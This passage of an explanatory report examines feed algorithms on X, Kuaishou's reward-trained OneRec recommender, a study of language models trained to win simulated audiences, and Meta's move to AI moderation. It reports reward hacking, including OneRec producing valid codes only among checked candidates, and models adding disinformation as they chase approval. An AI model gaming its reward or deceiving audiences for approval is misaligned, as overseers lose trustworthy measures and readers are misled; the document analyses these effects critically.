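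Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the study could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

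| Outcome after about seven weeks | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

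All the differences in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the other column are. On an index of every question about policy and current news, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching off moved them 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The second result can't be explained by too small a sample, since three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test subgroups reliably.

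The algorithm did not change either the party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one.

### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one even in the algorithmic feed, which is unsurprising in a sample with 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans, according to Straight Arrow News' *Social media like X changes your politics*. The algorithm had a much larger effect on which types of account appeared. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one, and political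 activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes a 2022 study that found Twitter was already amplifying the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries before Musk bought the company.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists it showed them. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off wouldn't remove those posts, because the user would still follow the accounts that post them. People who had used the algorithm all along had already followed accounts it showed them.

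The two groups might also have differed from the start. Users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who had were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held after the data were reweighted to even out such traits, but reweighting can't adjust for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a wish for control. An experiment on newly registered users, who have neither picked a feed nor followed anyone, would help separate the two explanations.

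If the algorithm affects which accounts people follow, the chronological timeline already reflects years of its recommendations. The timeline is then not a neutral baseline, and the comparison by Milli and colleagues may understate the algorithm's total influence.

### From a hostile feed to a harmed user

Engagement ranking selects hostile posts, and hostile posts make people feel worse about their political opponents. The 2023 audit doesn't show lasting harm to users, because participants reported their feelings right after reading each post. If such reactions accumulated, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed should have raised affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues estimate a change of −0.004 standard deviations on a measure that combines affective polarization with partisanship. They also found no significant effect on participants' wellbeing.

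Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had similar results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a team led by Andy Guess of Princeton moved consenting users to chronological feeds. These users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* lists two companion experiments with the same outcome, one reducing posts from like-minded sources and the other removing reshared posts. Removing reshares also lowered users' political knowledge, Reason (2023) reports.

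These null results are weaker than they look as evidence that ranking has no political effect. All three experiments took something away from people who had used the algorithm for years. On X, removing the algorithm didn't change people's opinions, but introducing it did. Nobody tested the effect of introducing the algorithm on Facebook or Instagram.

Under some conditions, what a feed shows changes how people feel about political opponents. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2021 field experiment in which seeing news through an algorithm changed affective polarization, and a later experiment changed it by reranking X posts that expressed partisan animosity. But the effects tend to be small. Across all the alternative rankers tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the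 50th percentile to about the 49th.

The shift in opinions on X is better established than any effect on polarization, but it's harder to call a harm because someone who cares more about immigration after seven weeks may feel better informed. The change in sources is more worrying because users who turned on a feed designed to hold their interest also got far fewer posts from news organisations, and the experiment provided no evidence that they had asked for this.

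Critics of the null results argue that short experiments miss slow changes, and the reversal in Facebook's two-year test of quality terms supports them. People also adapt what they write to the ranking. If angry posts reach more readers, people have a reason to write more of them, and these posts appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that reassigns individual users can't detect this effect, because both groups read posts by people competing for a high position in the same ranking system.

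Some researchers have tried to study such feedback directly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model with controlled experiments and finds that rewarding engagement in a personalised ranking polarises audiences. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for everyone and finds that the debate as a whole becomes less segregated, a change that a survey of individuals wouldn't show. These results make the feedback plausible, but the size of a simulated effect depends on the model's assumptions.

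The closest long-run evidence from the platform itself comes from Theo Serlin, a political economist at King's College London. He told Straight Arrow News that people who used Twitter before Musk bought it later became more conservative relative to people who hadn't used it. His research doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from those of other changes in the same period, such as Musk's cuts to moderation. The critics are right that the null results don't rule out slow effects, but nobody has yet shown how large those effects are.

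### What has changed since 2023

Phoenix still scores posts by predicted engagement, as X's ranking did in 2023, but the weights have changed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites documentation from 2023 in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In the August 2026 transcriptions, a reply counted ten times as much. X has also replaced the model, and its October 2026 changes put more emphasis on reading time. That could make the feed calmer, but the experiments from 2023 can't show whether it does.

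The code from the years in between doesn't settle the question either. X made a major update to its older code in 2025, although Social Media Today says it never did. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in that version where the working system depends on a model, list or setting that X left out. These gaps affect how X ranks posts and which ones it filters.

Two audits published in 2026 use newer data than the experiments. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. A language model operated each account as one of 14 invented people, deciding which posts to like and which authors to follow. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-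 and right-leaning accounts and showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. X was still using its old ranker, and the accounts never wrote replies, so the audit would miss any hostility that a user's own angry replies attract.

In the other audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values and compared their For You and Following feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Epstein's explanation is that X weights replies heavily, although they make up under 7% of interactions, and that people often reply in anger. The pattern was stronger for Democrats. Epstein doesn't know why, but suggests that X may have more right-wing posts or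 that Democrats may engage more with posts they dislike.

This result may be consistent with an earlier audit that seems to contradict it, because a feed can favour a user's own side and still add posts from the other. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the ranker raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left participants who followed them. For Democrats in the 2023 experiment, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one.

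Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the findings were out of date. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports him saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to the ragebait people saw, and that in July 2026 X had given it a 15-fold boost for posts by friends. If the boost multiplies the reply term and the reply weight is 5, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply would add 0.75 to its score, while a stranger's provocation with a 10% chance would add 0.50. That could well push ragebait from strangers down the feed, although it would also reward quarrels among friends. Bier claimed a reduction by an order of magnitude, but this is his own figure, and Engadget's reporter hadn't noticed an improvement.

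Such claims may now be harder to check than they were in 2023. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 news report that X had begun ranking the Following feed by algorithm too. Anyone repeating these experiments would first have to make sure that the comparison feed is still chronological.

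## Models trained on audience response: Kuaishou's video feed and simulated social media

X's Phoenix ranker predicts how a viewer will react to each post, and a separate formula turns those predictions into a ranking. A company can also train a model to produce whatever gets the best response. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, trains OneRec this way to choose videos for part of its feed. In a simulation, two researchers at Stanford University trained language models this way to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and checked whether the models became less honest as they became more popular.

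Kuaishou earns most of its money from its users' attention. Kuaishou (2026) reported that it averaged 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 and that online marketing made up 56.6% of its revenue. Marketing revenue rose by 9.3% in the first quarter, which Kuaishou (2026) attributed mainly to wider use of AI in its marketing services.

### Videos as short codes

Kuaishou's older recommender had the usual separate stages for retrieval and ranking. According to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), more than half of its serving resources went to communication and storage. The stages also had conflicting targets, since Kuaishou has hundreds of goals for users, creators and its own business. OneRec is a single generative model that does the work of all the stages.

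A language model builds every sentence from a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Kuaishou has billions of videos and constantly receives new ones, so it can't give each video its own vocabulary entry and instead represents each with a sequence of three codes. A small model that handles text and images first processes the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames. Another network compresses the result into a short numerical description. Kuaishou trains this network to give similar descriptions to videos that attract the same users, so the description reflects user behaviour as well as content.

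To turn the description into codes, a program finds the nearest of several thousand reference points and records that point's index as the first code. It subtracts the point from the description, matches the remainder to a second set of points to get the second code, and repeats the step with a third set. For example, suppose the description is the single number 7.3 and the first set contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest point is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second set contains −2, 0 and 2, the program chooses 2 and passes the remaining 0.3 to the third set. The first code gives a broad category, and the other two narrow it down. With 8,192 points in each set, a size that Kuaishou tested, three codes allow about 550 billion combinations.

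When someone opens the feed, OneRec processes their age and gender, their last 20 interactions, 256 videos they reacted to strongly, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos they have watched. It then predicts the three codes of a video to recommend, one at a time, each based on the ones before it. The live system generates 512 candidates this way and looks up the corresponding videos. A reward model can then pick the best ones.

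*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec as generating a whole list for each session, which would let it account for how the videos fit together. The version in the technical report generates and scores each video separately, so, like Phoenix, it doesn't evaluate the feed as a whole.

### A learned reward for engagement

OneRec first learns to predict the codes of videos that Kuaishou has already shown people. Because the older recommender chose those videos, this training mostly teaches OneRec to imitate it. To go beyond imitation, Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well.

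The score comes from another network, P-Score, which Kuaishou trains on users' past reactions. Parts of this network learn to predict individual reactions, such as clicks, likes and long views. A final part combines what they have learned with information about the user and the video to produce one number. X applies the same weights to every viewer, whereas P-Score can learn that a like means less from someone who likes everything. Engineers still choose how much each reaction counts during P-Score's training, but the final trade-off between reactions is spread across the network's parameters. Publishing those choices therefore wouldn't show how much a particular person's like counts.

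In each round of reinforcement learning, OneRec generates a group of candidate videos for one user, and P-Score rates them. The program subtracts the group's average from each rating and divides by the standard deviation. If four videos have ratings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their adjusted values are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the last video more likely and the first less likely. The adjusted values are relative to the group, so the best of four poor videos still gets a positive value. Kuaishou found that groups of 512 worked better than groups of 128, while groups of 2,048 added little further improvement.

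Nobody watches most of these candidates, so the reinforcement learning relies on P-Score's predictions of what people would do. A parallel stage of training uses real viewing data, but Kuaishou first drops the half of sessions with the shortest play time. This favours videos from sessions in which people kept watching.

Kuaishou faced an easily measured version of the proxy problem when it tried to keep OneRec's codes valid. Most possible combinations don't match any video, and after reinforcement learning more than half of the codes OneRec generated were invalid. The engineers added a reward for valid codes. When they applied it to the five most probable of 128 candidates, those five were soon valid every time, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose and then fell. The model had learned to produce valid codes only among the candidates being checked. Choosing the five at random fixed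 this and raised validity to 95%. The fix was simple because a program can look up whether a code matches a video, whereas no program can look up whether a video was worth someone's time.

In one test with a simpler reward, Kuaishou rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance that the user would view the video. With 512 candidates per request, time in the app rose by 1.75% compared with the old recommender, but people watched 13.9% fewer videos. Kuaishou warns that this reward doesn't necessarily produce good recommendations.

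Reinforcement learning caused only part of that drop. Without it, users watched 4.2% fewer videos than with the old system when OneRec generated 32 candidates, and 15.5% fewer when it generated 512. This is probably because picking the best of a larger pool also optimizes more strongly for the target.

Kuaishou also compared training candidates generated by the original model with candidates generated by the latest version of the model in training. Using the latest version raised the predicted viewing rate by a further 5.6%, but actual time in the app by only about 0.04%. The company attributes the difference to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model raised its score without much improving what the score was supposed to measure. Switching to P-Score increased both time in the app and the number of videos watched, compared with OneRec without that reward.

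### Rewards for the platform's other aims

Without intervention, OneRec gave much more exposure to what Kuaishou calls viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and recut videos of uneven quality. Engineers therefore set a target share for these videos. When the videos exceed that share, the program multiplies their P-Score by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.5, for example, would lower a video's score from 0.30 to 0.15. Exposure of these videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

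This is good evidence that a platform can correct a specific side effect of its reward without losing engagement. The correction depends on the company noticing the effect, being able to label the videos and wanting fewer of them. Kuaishou had a business reason to want fewer because it thought the farms could damage its community of creators. Kuaishou doesn't report a similar correction for, say, videos that humiliate someone, which might keep viewers watching without hurting the company.

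Kuaishou also lists commercial needs among the aims it can add to the reward. BestHub's *Generative Recommendation at Kuaishou*, a second-hand summary of a company event, reports that Kuaishou trained an advertising version of the system to make choices more closely aligned with revenue. So the same method that suppresses content farms can make a feed more commercial.

### What Kuaishou gained

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on its main app and on Kuaishou Lite, giving 5% of traffic to the experimental group. The table shows the change in time spent in the app.

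| Comparison | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec alone, against the existing system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec with reward-based selection, against the existing system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| OneRec with reward-based selection, against the existing system with its cache off | +0.20% | +0.55% |

With the generative model alone, users spent about as much time as with the old recommender, but likes fell by 2% or more in both apps. Nearly all the gain in time spent came from using the reward model to choose among OneRec's candidates.

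The last row matters because OneRec took over requests that the old system had answered with leftover recommendations from a cache, to save computing power at busy times. These requests make up about 25% of the traffic in Kuaishou's two main feeds. Fresh recommendations would have helped even without a new model. When Kuaishou compared OneRec with the old system running live for everyone, more than half of the gain disappeared, and likes on Kuaishou Lite were 1.71% lower with OneRec.

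For someone who spends two hours a day in the main app, a 0.54% gain adds about 39 seconds and a 0.20% gain adds about 14. Kuaishou treats even 0.1% as a significant change, which is reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

The savings are more striking, as Kuaishou puts OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of a traditional pipeline's, largely because the chips spend more of their time on useful calculation and less on moving data. That would be a strong reason to switch even if users' behaviour didn't change. OneRec now handles all requests for local services, such as offers from nearby businesses, after a test in which the number of orders rose by 17.9%.

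These figures come from the company itself, and all of them concern engagement, sales or cost. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *OneRec* that an earlier version also increased watch time by 1.6%. None of these results shows whether people were more satisfied with their feeds, or whether the videos became more hostile or less accurate. Outside researchers have at least been able to study those questions on X.

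Kuaishou has since extended the design. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) lists OneRec-V2, OneRec-Think, OpenOneRec and OneReason among OneRec's successors, and *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) cites related systems for live streaming and large-scale advertising. *OneMall* (2026) applies the approach to Kuaishou's online shopping. The name OneRec-Think refers to written reasoning about recommendations. The 2025 system could not do this, and Kuaishou had not yet connected it to a general language model.

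### Language models that compete for approval

OneRec can only choose among existing videos. When a language model writes a post, a reward for audience approval can also change what the post claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. They use the title phrase to mean competitive success gained by sacrificing safe and honest behaviour.

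The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign messages based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

For every item, a model wrote two versions, setting out its reasoning before each one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 characters. Each character commented on both versions and chose one to buy, vote for or like. El and Zou used these responses in two ways.

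Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. The model then trains on the preferred text and the reasoning that led to it, which makes it more likely to write in the same way. For example, if 13 of the 20 characters prefer a pitch that opens with a bold promise, the model trains on that pitch.

Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character said about the two versions. El and Zou expected this to teach the model which parts of a message worked, because a comment can give a reason a pitch won, such as that its promise sounded exciting, which a vote of 13 to 7 doesn't show. On average, models trained this way won slightly more often than those trained with rejection fine-tuning, and the harm was similar.

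The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. The other rows show how often a judging model, GPT-4o, found a problem before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate after training | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** win rate after training | 53.0% | 54.9% |
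| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** win rate after training | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most in relative terms, by 189%, from about 17 of 1,024 posts to about 49.

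El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. For the election results, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm. The table above instead keeps each model's gains and harms together.

The individual results don't consistently fit the idea of a bargain. Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat more misleading, although customers barely preferred them. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Competition for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less honest.

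### How far the simulation reaches

The judging model used narrow definitions of disinformation and populism. It counted a post as disinformation if it included any number that wasn't in the source article. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrongly wrote that 80 people had died. The same rule would also have flagged a true figure from another source and missed a false claim that didn't include a number. For populism, the judging model looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate might use sincerely.

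El and Zou checked the judge against their own reading of 100 examples. Its labels matched theirs well on most measures, but it missed four of the ten posts they considered to be encouraging unsafe acts. The true rates of such posts may therefore be higher than those in the table, though ten examples are too few to estimate by how much.

The simulated audience is a larger problem. Its characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation in Qwen's posts still rose by 77% when El and Zou used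 text feedback. Part of the harm thus seems to depend on which audience the model is trained to please.

They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch sells better. However, the result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. The study also didn't test whether people would reward the same falsehoods as the simulated audience. A real customer who orders a silicone watch case and receives one made of something else can return it and write a bad review.

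El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen versions, which makes the cause of the harm harder to establish. Any further training on a model's own writing might make it less faithful to the source. The result for Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in approval, is consistent with this explanation. Training one copy on the audience's favourites and another on random picks would show how much of the harm came from the audience's choices.

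Both models are also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may be better at staying faithful to a source or at inventing plausible claims. El and Zou also trained a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, and its sales pitches gained about as much approval as Llama's. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could avoid that check by training an open model on its own computers, and the cost would be low because each training run took only one or two hours on a single specialised chip.

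### Why a reward can select for harm it doesn't measure

For both OneRec and the models in El and Zou's experiment, if a harmful feature makes an output slightly more popular and the reward depends only on popularity, training will make that feature more common even though nobody asked for it.

Suppose a model exaggerates in 10% of its drafts. It writes two drafts for each post, and the audience picks one. Both drafts are honest in 81% of pairs and both exaggerate in 1%. In the remaining 18%, an exaggerated draft competes with an honest one. If the audience prefers the exaggerated draft 60% of the time, the share of exaggeration among the winners is:

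1% + 0.60 × 18% = 11.8%

If the model learns to write exactly like the winners, it now exaggerates in 11.8% of drafts. After five such rounds the share is 22%, and after ten it is 43%. In general, when a share *p* of drafts exaggerates and an exaggerated draft beats an honest one with probability *w*, each round changes the share by:

(2*w* − 1) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the audience is indifferent to exaggeration, *w* is 0.5 and the share stays the same. If it slightly dislikes exaggeration and *w* is 0.4, one round reduces the share from 10% to 8.2%. The disinformation in Llama's posts may have decreased in this way. Whether the share rises or falls depends only on whether the model's harmful drafts tend to win more approval than its other drafts, or less.

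Picking from more candidates strengthens the effect. If harm and predicted engagement both follow bell curves and have a weak correlation of 0.2, the more engaging of two candidates will be 0.11 standard deviations more harmful than average, and the most engaging of 512 will be about 0.61 standard deviations more harmful. OneRec chooses from a pool of that size, so even a weak link between engagement and harm could noticeably affect its feed.

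Penalizing the harm in the reward can reverse the effect. Suppose a checker disqualifies some of the exaggerated drafts that compete with honest ones. With *w* at 0.6, the checker would need to catch only one in six to stop exaggeration from spreading, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. If it caught half, the share of exaggeration would fall from 10% to 6.4% in one round. Kuaishou's penalty for content farms and methods that train a recommender under a safety constraint use the same principle.

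However, the checker changes what the model learns, because exaggerations the checker misses still win 60% of their contests with honest drafts. Over several rounds, they make up a growing share of the remaining exaggeration. The checker would then catch a smaller fraction than it did at the start, and its count of violations would understate the problem.

### When model output becomes training data

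In both cases, the reward comes from a model standing in for the audience. P-Score predicts reactions to OneRec's candidate videos, and GPT-4o-mini simulates the customers, voters and social media users. Recommenders are also retrained on how people responded to earlier recommendations, so the effects of a model's mistakes can enter its training data and look like facts about its users.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated this loop with records of films, books and local businesses. The researchers split the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, a recommender that uses a language model suggested items to everyone who had been active in the real data. The researchers added the suggestions to each person's history as if the person had consumed them, then retrained the recommender on the enlarged record before the next period.

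One study examined three uses of a language model: inventing plausible interactions for items that nobody has rated, writing profiles of users and items, and recommending items directly. The profiles contained many errors from the start. For film viewers, the model inferred the wrong occupation 93% of the time and the wrong gender 25% of the time. It described many people as film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. When it inferred each user's age twice from the same information, its two answers differed for 21% of users.

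The direct recommender also made up items that weren't in the catalogue, in about 4% of its film recommendations, 7% of its book recommendations and 13% of its business recommendations. OneRec's invalid codes are a similar failure, but a platform can easily discard a code that doesn't match a video. A false profile is harder to detect because it looks like any other profile, and it affects every later recommendation.

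Most of these errors persisted over the five periods without growing much. The share of film viewers described as male, for example, rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. But the bias towards popular items and the separation between groups of users both increased. Park and colleagues divided the users into two groups according to how the direct recommender represented them internally. On the film data, the distance between the centres of the groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender showed little or no such drift.

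The two groups had watched almost the same mix of genres and received equally popular recommendations, so increasingly different tastes seem unlikely to explain their growing separation. Park and colleagues think the recommender was relying on its own earlier suggestions. For 86–92% of users, the item in their history that received the most attention from the model was one the model had added. When the researchers replaced half of the added items with ones people had actually consumed, this figure fell to 45–65%.

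These attention percentages show that the model fails to discount its own suggestions, which is enough to keep the loop going, but they don't show that it prefers them. In the first version, the model had added every recent item, so a recommender that simply attends to recent items would produce a very high figure. In the second, it had added half of them, so a recommender that ignored where items came from would produce a figure near 50%, which is roughly the result observed.

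The accuracy results are stronger evidence for using real behaviour. On the film data, the share of people's actual choices that the recommender suggested fell by up to 6% over the five periods when every added item came from the recommender itself, but rose by 24% when half of the items came from real behaviour.

Park and colleagues call the fully model-driven version a stress test, since no real audience accepts everything it is offered. Kuaishou's users can skip a video, and their reactions correct OneRec in a way that the simulated users could not. But they can only react to videos that some recommender has chosen for them. If OneRec wrongly predicts that someone dislikes cooking videos and stops showing them any, that person's viewing history will contain no evidence of the error.

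## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

Each time a viewer skips a video on Kuaishou, it slightly corrects the recommender. Moderation has no such steady signal, so platforms have relied on human reviewers to catch the mistakes of their automated systems. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is now replacing many of its reviewers with language models. It says the models make fewer mistakes than people. Some of its employees say the models remove harmless posts and that users now struggle to reach anyone who can restore them.

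### From second opinion to replacement

In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced steps to allow more speech and cut back automated enforcement. In a post quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, he wrote that scanning for every type of violation had led to too many mistakes. As part of the change, Meta used language models for a second check on some posts before acting against them. It also used the models to take posts out of review queues when Meta was confident they broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for doubtful cases.

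A model can do only limited damage in these supporting roles. If it gives a second opinion on a removal, its worst mistake is to leave up a post that should have been removed. If it clears posts from a review queue, it can miss violations but can't take anything down. A model that replaces the reviewer can wrongly leave posts up or wrongly remove them, and nobody sees its decision unless a user appeals or Meta happens to audit it.

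By the end of 2025, Meta was preparing to replace human reviewers with language models. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which language models were better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common trick of scammers. The company planned to move to such models "over the next few years".

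In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. These vendors include Accenture, whose employees review posts for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta again said the change would take a few years and promised to deploy the new AI systems only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods.

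The change then happened much faster than that timescale suggested. On 25 June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes the figure to four people familiar with the matter, who expected human review to fall further by the end of the year, and by more than 90% for some types of content.

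Summaries of the report disagree about when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder gives 2025, whereas 凤凰网科技 and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* both give "this year", meaning 2026. The Decoder's date is almost certainly a mistake, because Meta was still describing tests in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy the new systems.

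Half of all review requests is also much less than half of all moderation, because Meta's older automation already handled about 90% of the workload, according to company figures in Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. If people used to handle 10 of every 100 cases, the change reported in June would leave them with five, and a 90% cut would leave them with one.

Meta changed the underlying model during the same months. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini, but by June had told staff to switch to Muse Spark, a model from its own Superintelligence Labs. Owning the model gives Meta more control over it, but testing a system on Gemini doesn't show how well it works on Muse Spark.

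### What Meta's figures measure

Meta's main claim is that language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. Ekonomichna Pravda reports that in June the company attributed these figures to preliminary tests since March. In November, it attributed the same figures to its "latest tests", in a statement quoted in Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). The match is odd because Meta had ordered a switch of models between the two statements. New tests may have produced the same rounded figures, or Meta may have repeated the old ones.

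Both figures are relative, so their importance depends on how often the human reviewers were wrong. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly, which is close to the precision Meta publishes for all its enforcement on Facebook. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove about 78 posts wrongly instead of 90, and 1,001 correctly instead of 910. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from 9% to about 7%.

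But Meta may also count missed violations as mistakes, and then the same percentages could hide a rise in wrongful removals. Take a set of posts with 1,200 violations:

| | Reviewers | Models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 800 | 880 | +10% |
| Violations missed | 400 | 320 | −20% |
| Permitted posts removed | 100 | 115 | +15% |
| All mistakes | 500 | 435 | −13% |

These invented results match both of Meta's percentages, yet the models remove 15 more harmless posts than the reviewers do. Infobae notes that Meta's figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified, and that the accounts it consulted don't explain what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered.

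In March, Meta said that its new systems catch twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. This would be a large improvement if the systems and the teams had judged the same posts. If they hadn't, the systems could have caught twice as much just by examining more posts. Suppose a team examines 1,000 posts with 100 violations and catches 90, while a model examines 10,000 posts with 1,000 violations and catches 180. The model catches twice as many violations, but it misses 82% of the violations in its posts, while the team misses 10%.

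The systems also stop 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, which Meta says no review team had caught before. The company doesn't say how many legitimate messages the systems also stopped. It is hard to tell what share of all such attempts the 5,000 represent. For comparison, Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, or about 436,000 a day, though these are a different kind of scam.

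Meta's case is more convincing where a violation shows up only in a combination of signals. In one example, a system stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which might look harmless to a reviewer on its own. In another, user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% after Meta introduced the new systems. Reports can fall for other reasons, but this figure comes from users rather than Meta's own graders.

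Detecting this kind of fraud is a different task from deciding whether a joke is a slur, so good results on impersonation are only weak evidence of how well language models will judge satire or political insult. Meta's older classifiers did badly on both, and a wrong decision there silences someone.

### How a model can outperform the people it learned from

The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, including, according to Heise, decisions on appeals. They could make fewer measured mistakes than those reviewers only if Meta used something other than the reviewers' own decisions as the right answers. Otherwise, the reviewers would have scored 100%.

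Meta must therefore be using another standard. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. By that standard, a model can do better than an ordinary reviewer because it learns from many people. Suppose three reviewers each judge posts correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of decisions can learn the usual answer and ignore the mistakes people made when tired or rushed. Decisions on appeal also help because a second person has already corrected the first.

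So Meta's claim is plausible, but pooling decisions removes only the mistakes that reviewers make independently. If most of them take a reclaimed slur for an insult, the majority vote will be wrong too, and the model will learn the error. Experienced reviewers who work from the same guidance may well make the same mistake, and Meta's test would then mark the model's wrong answer as correct.

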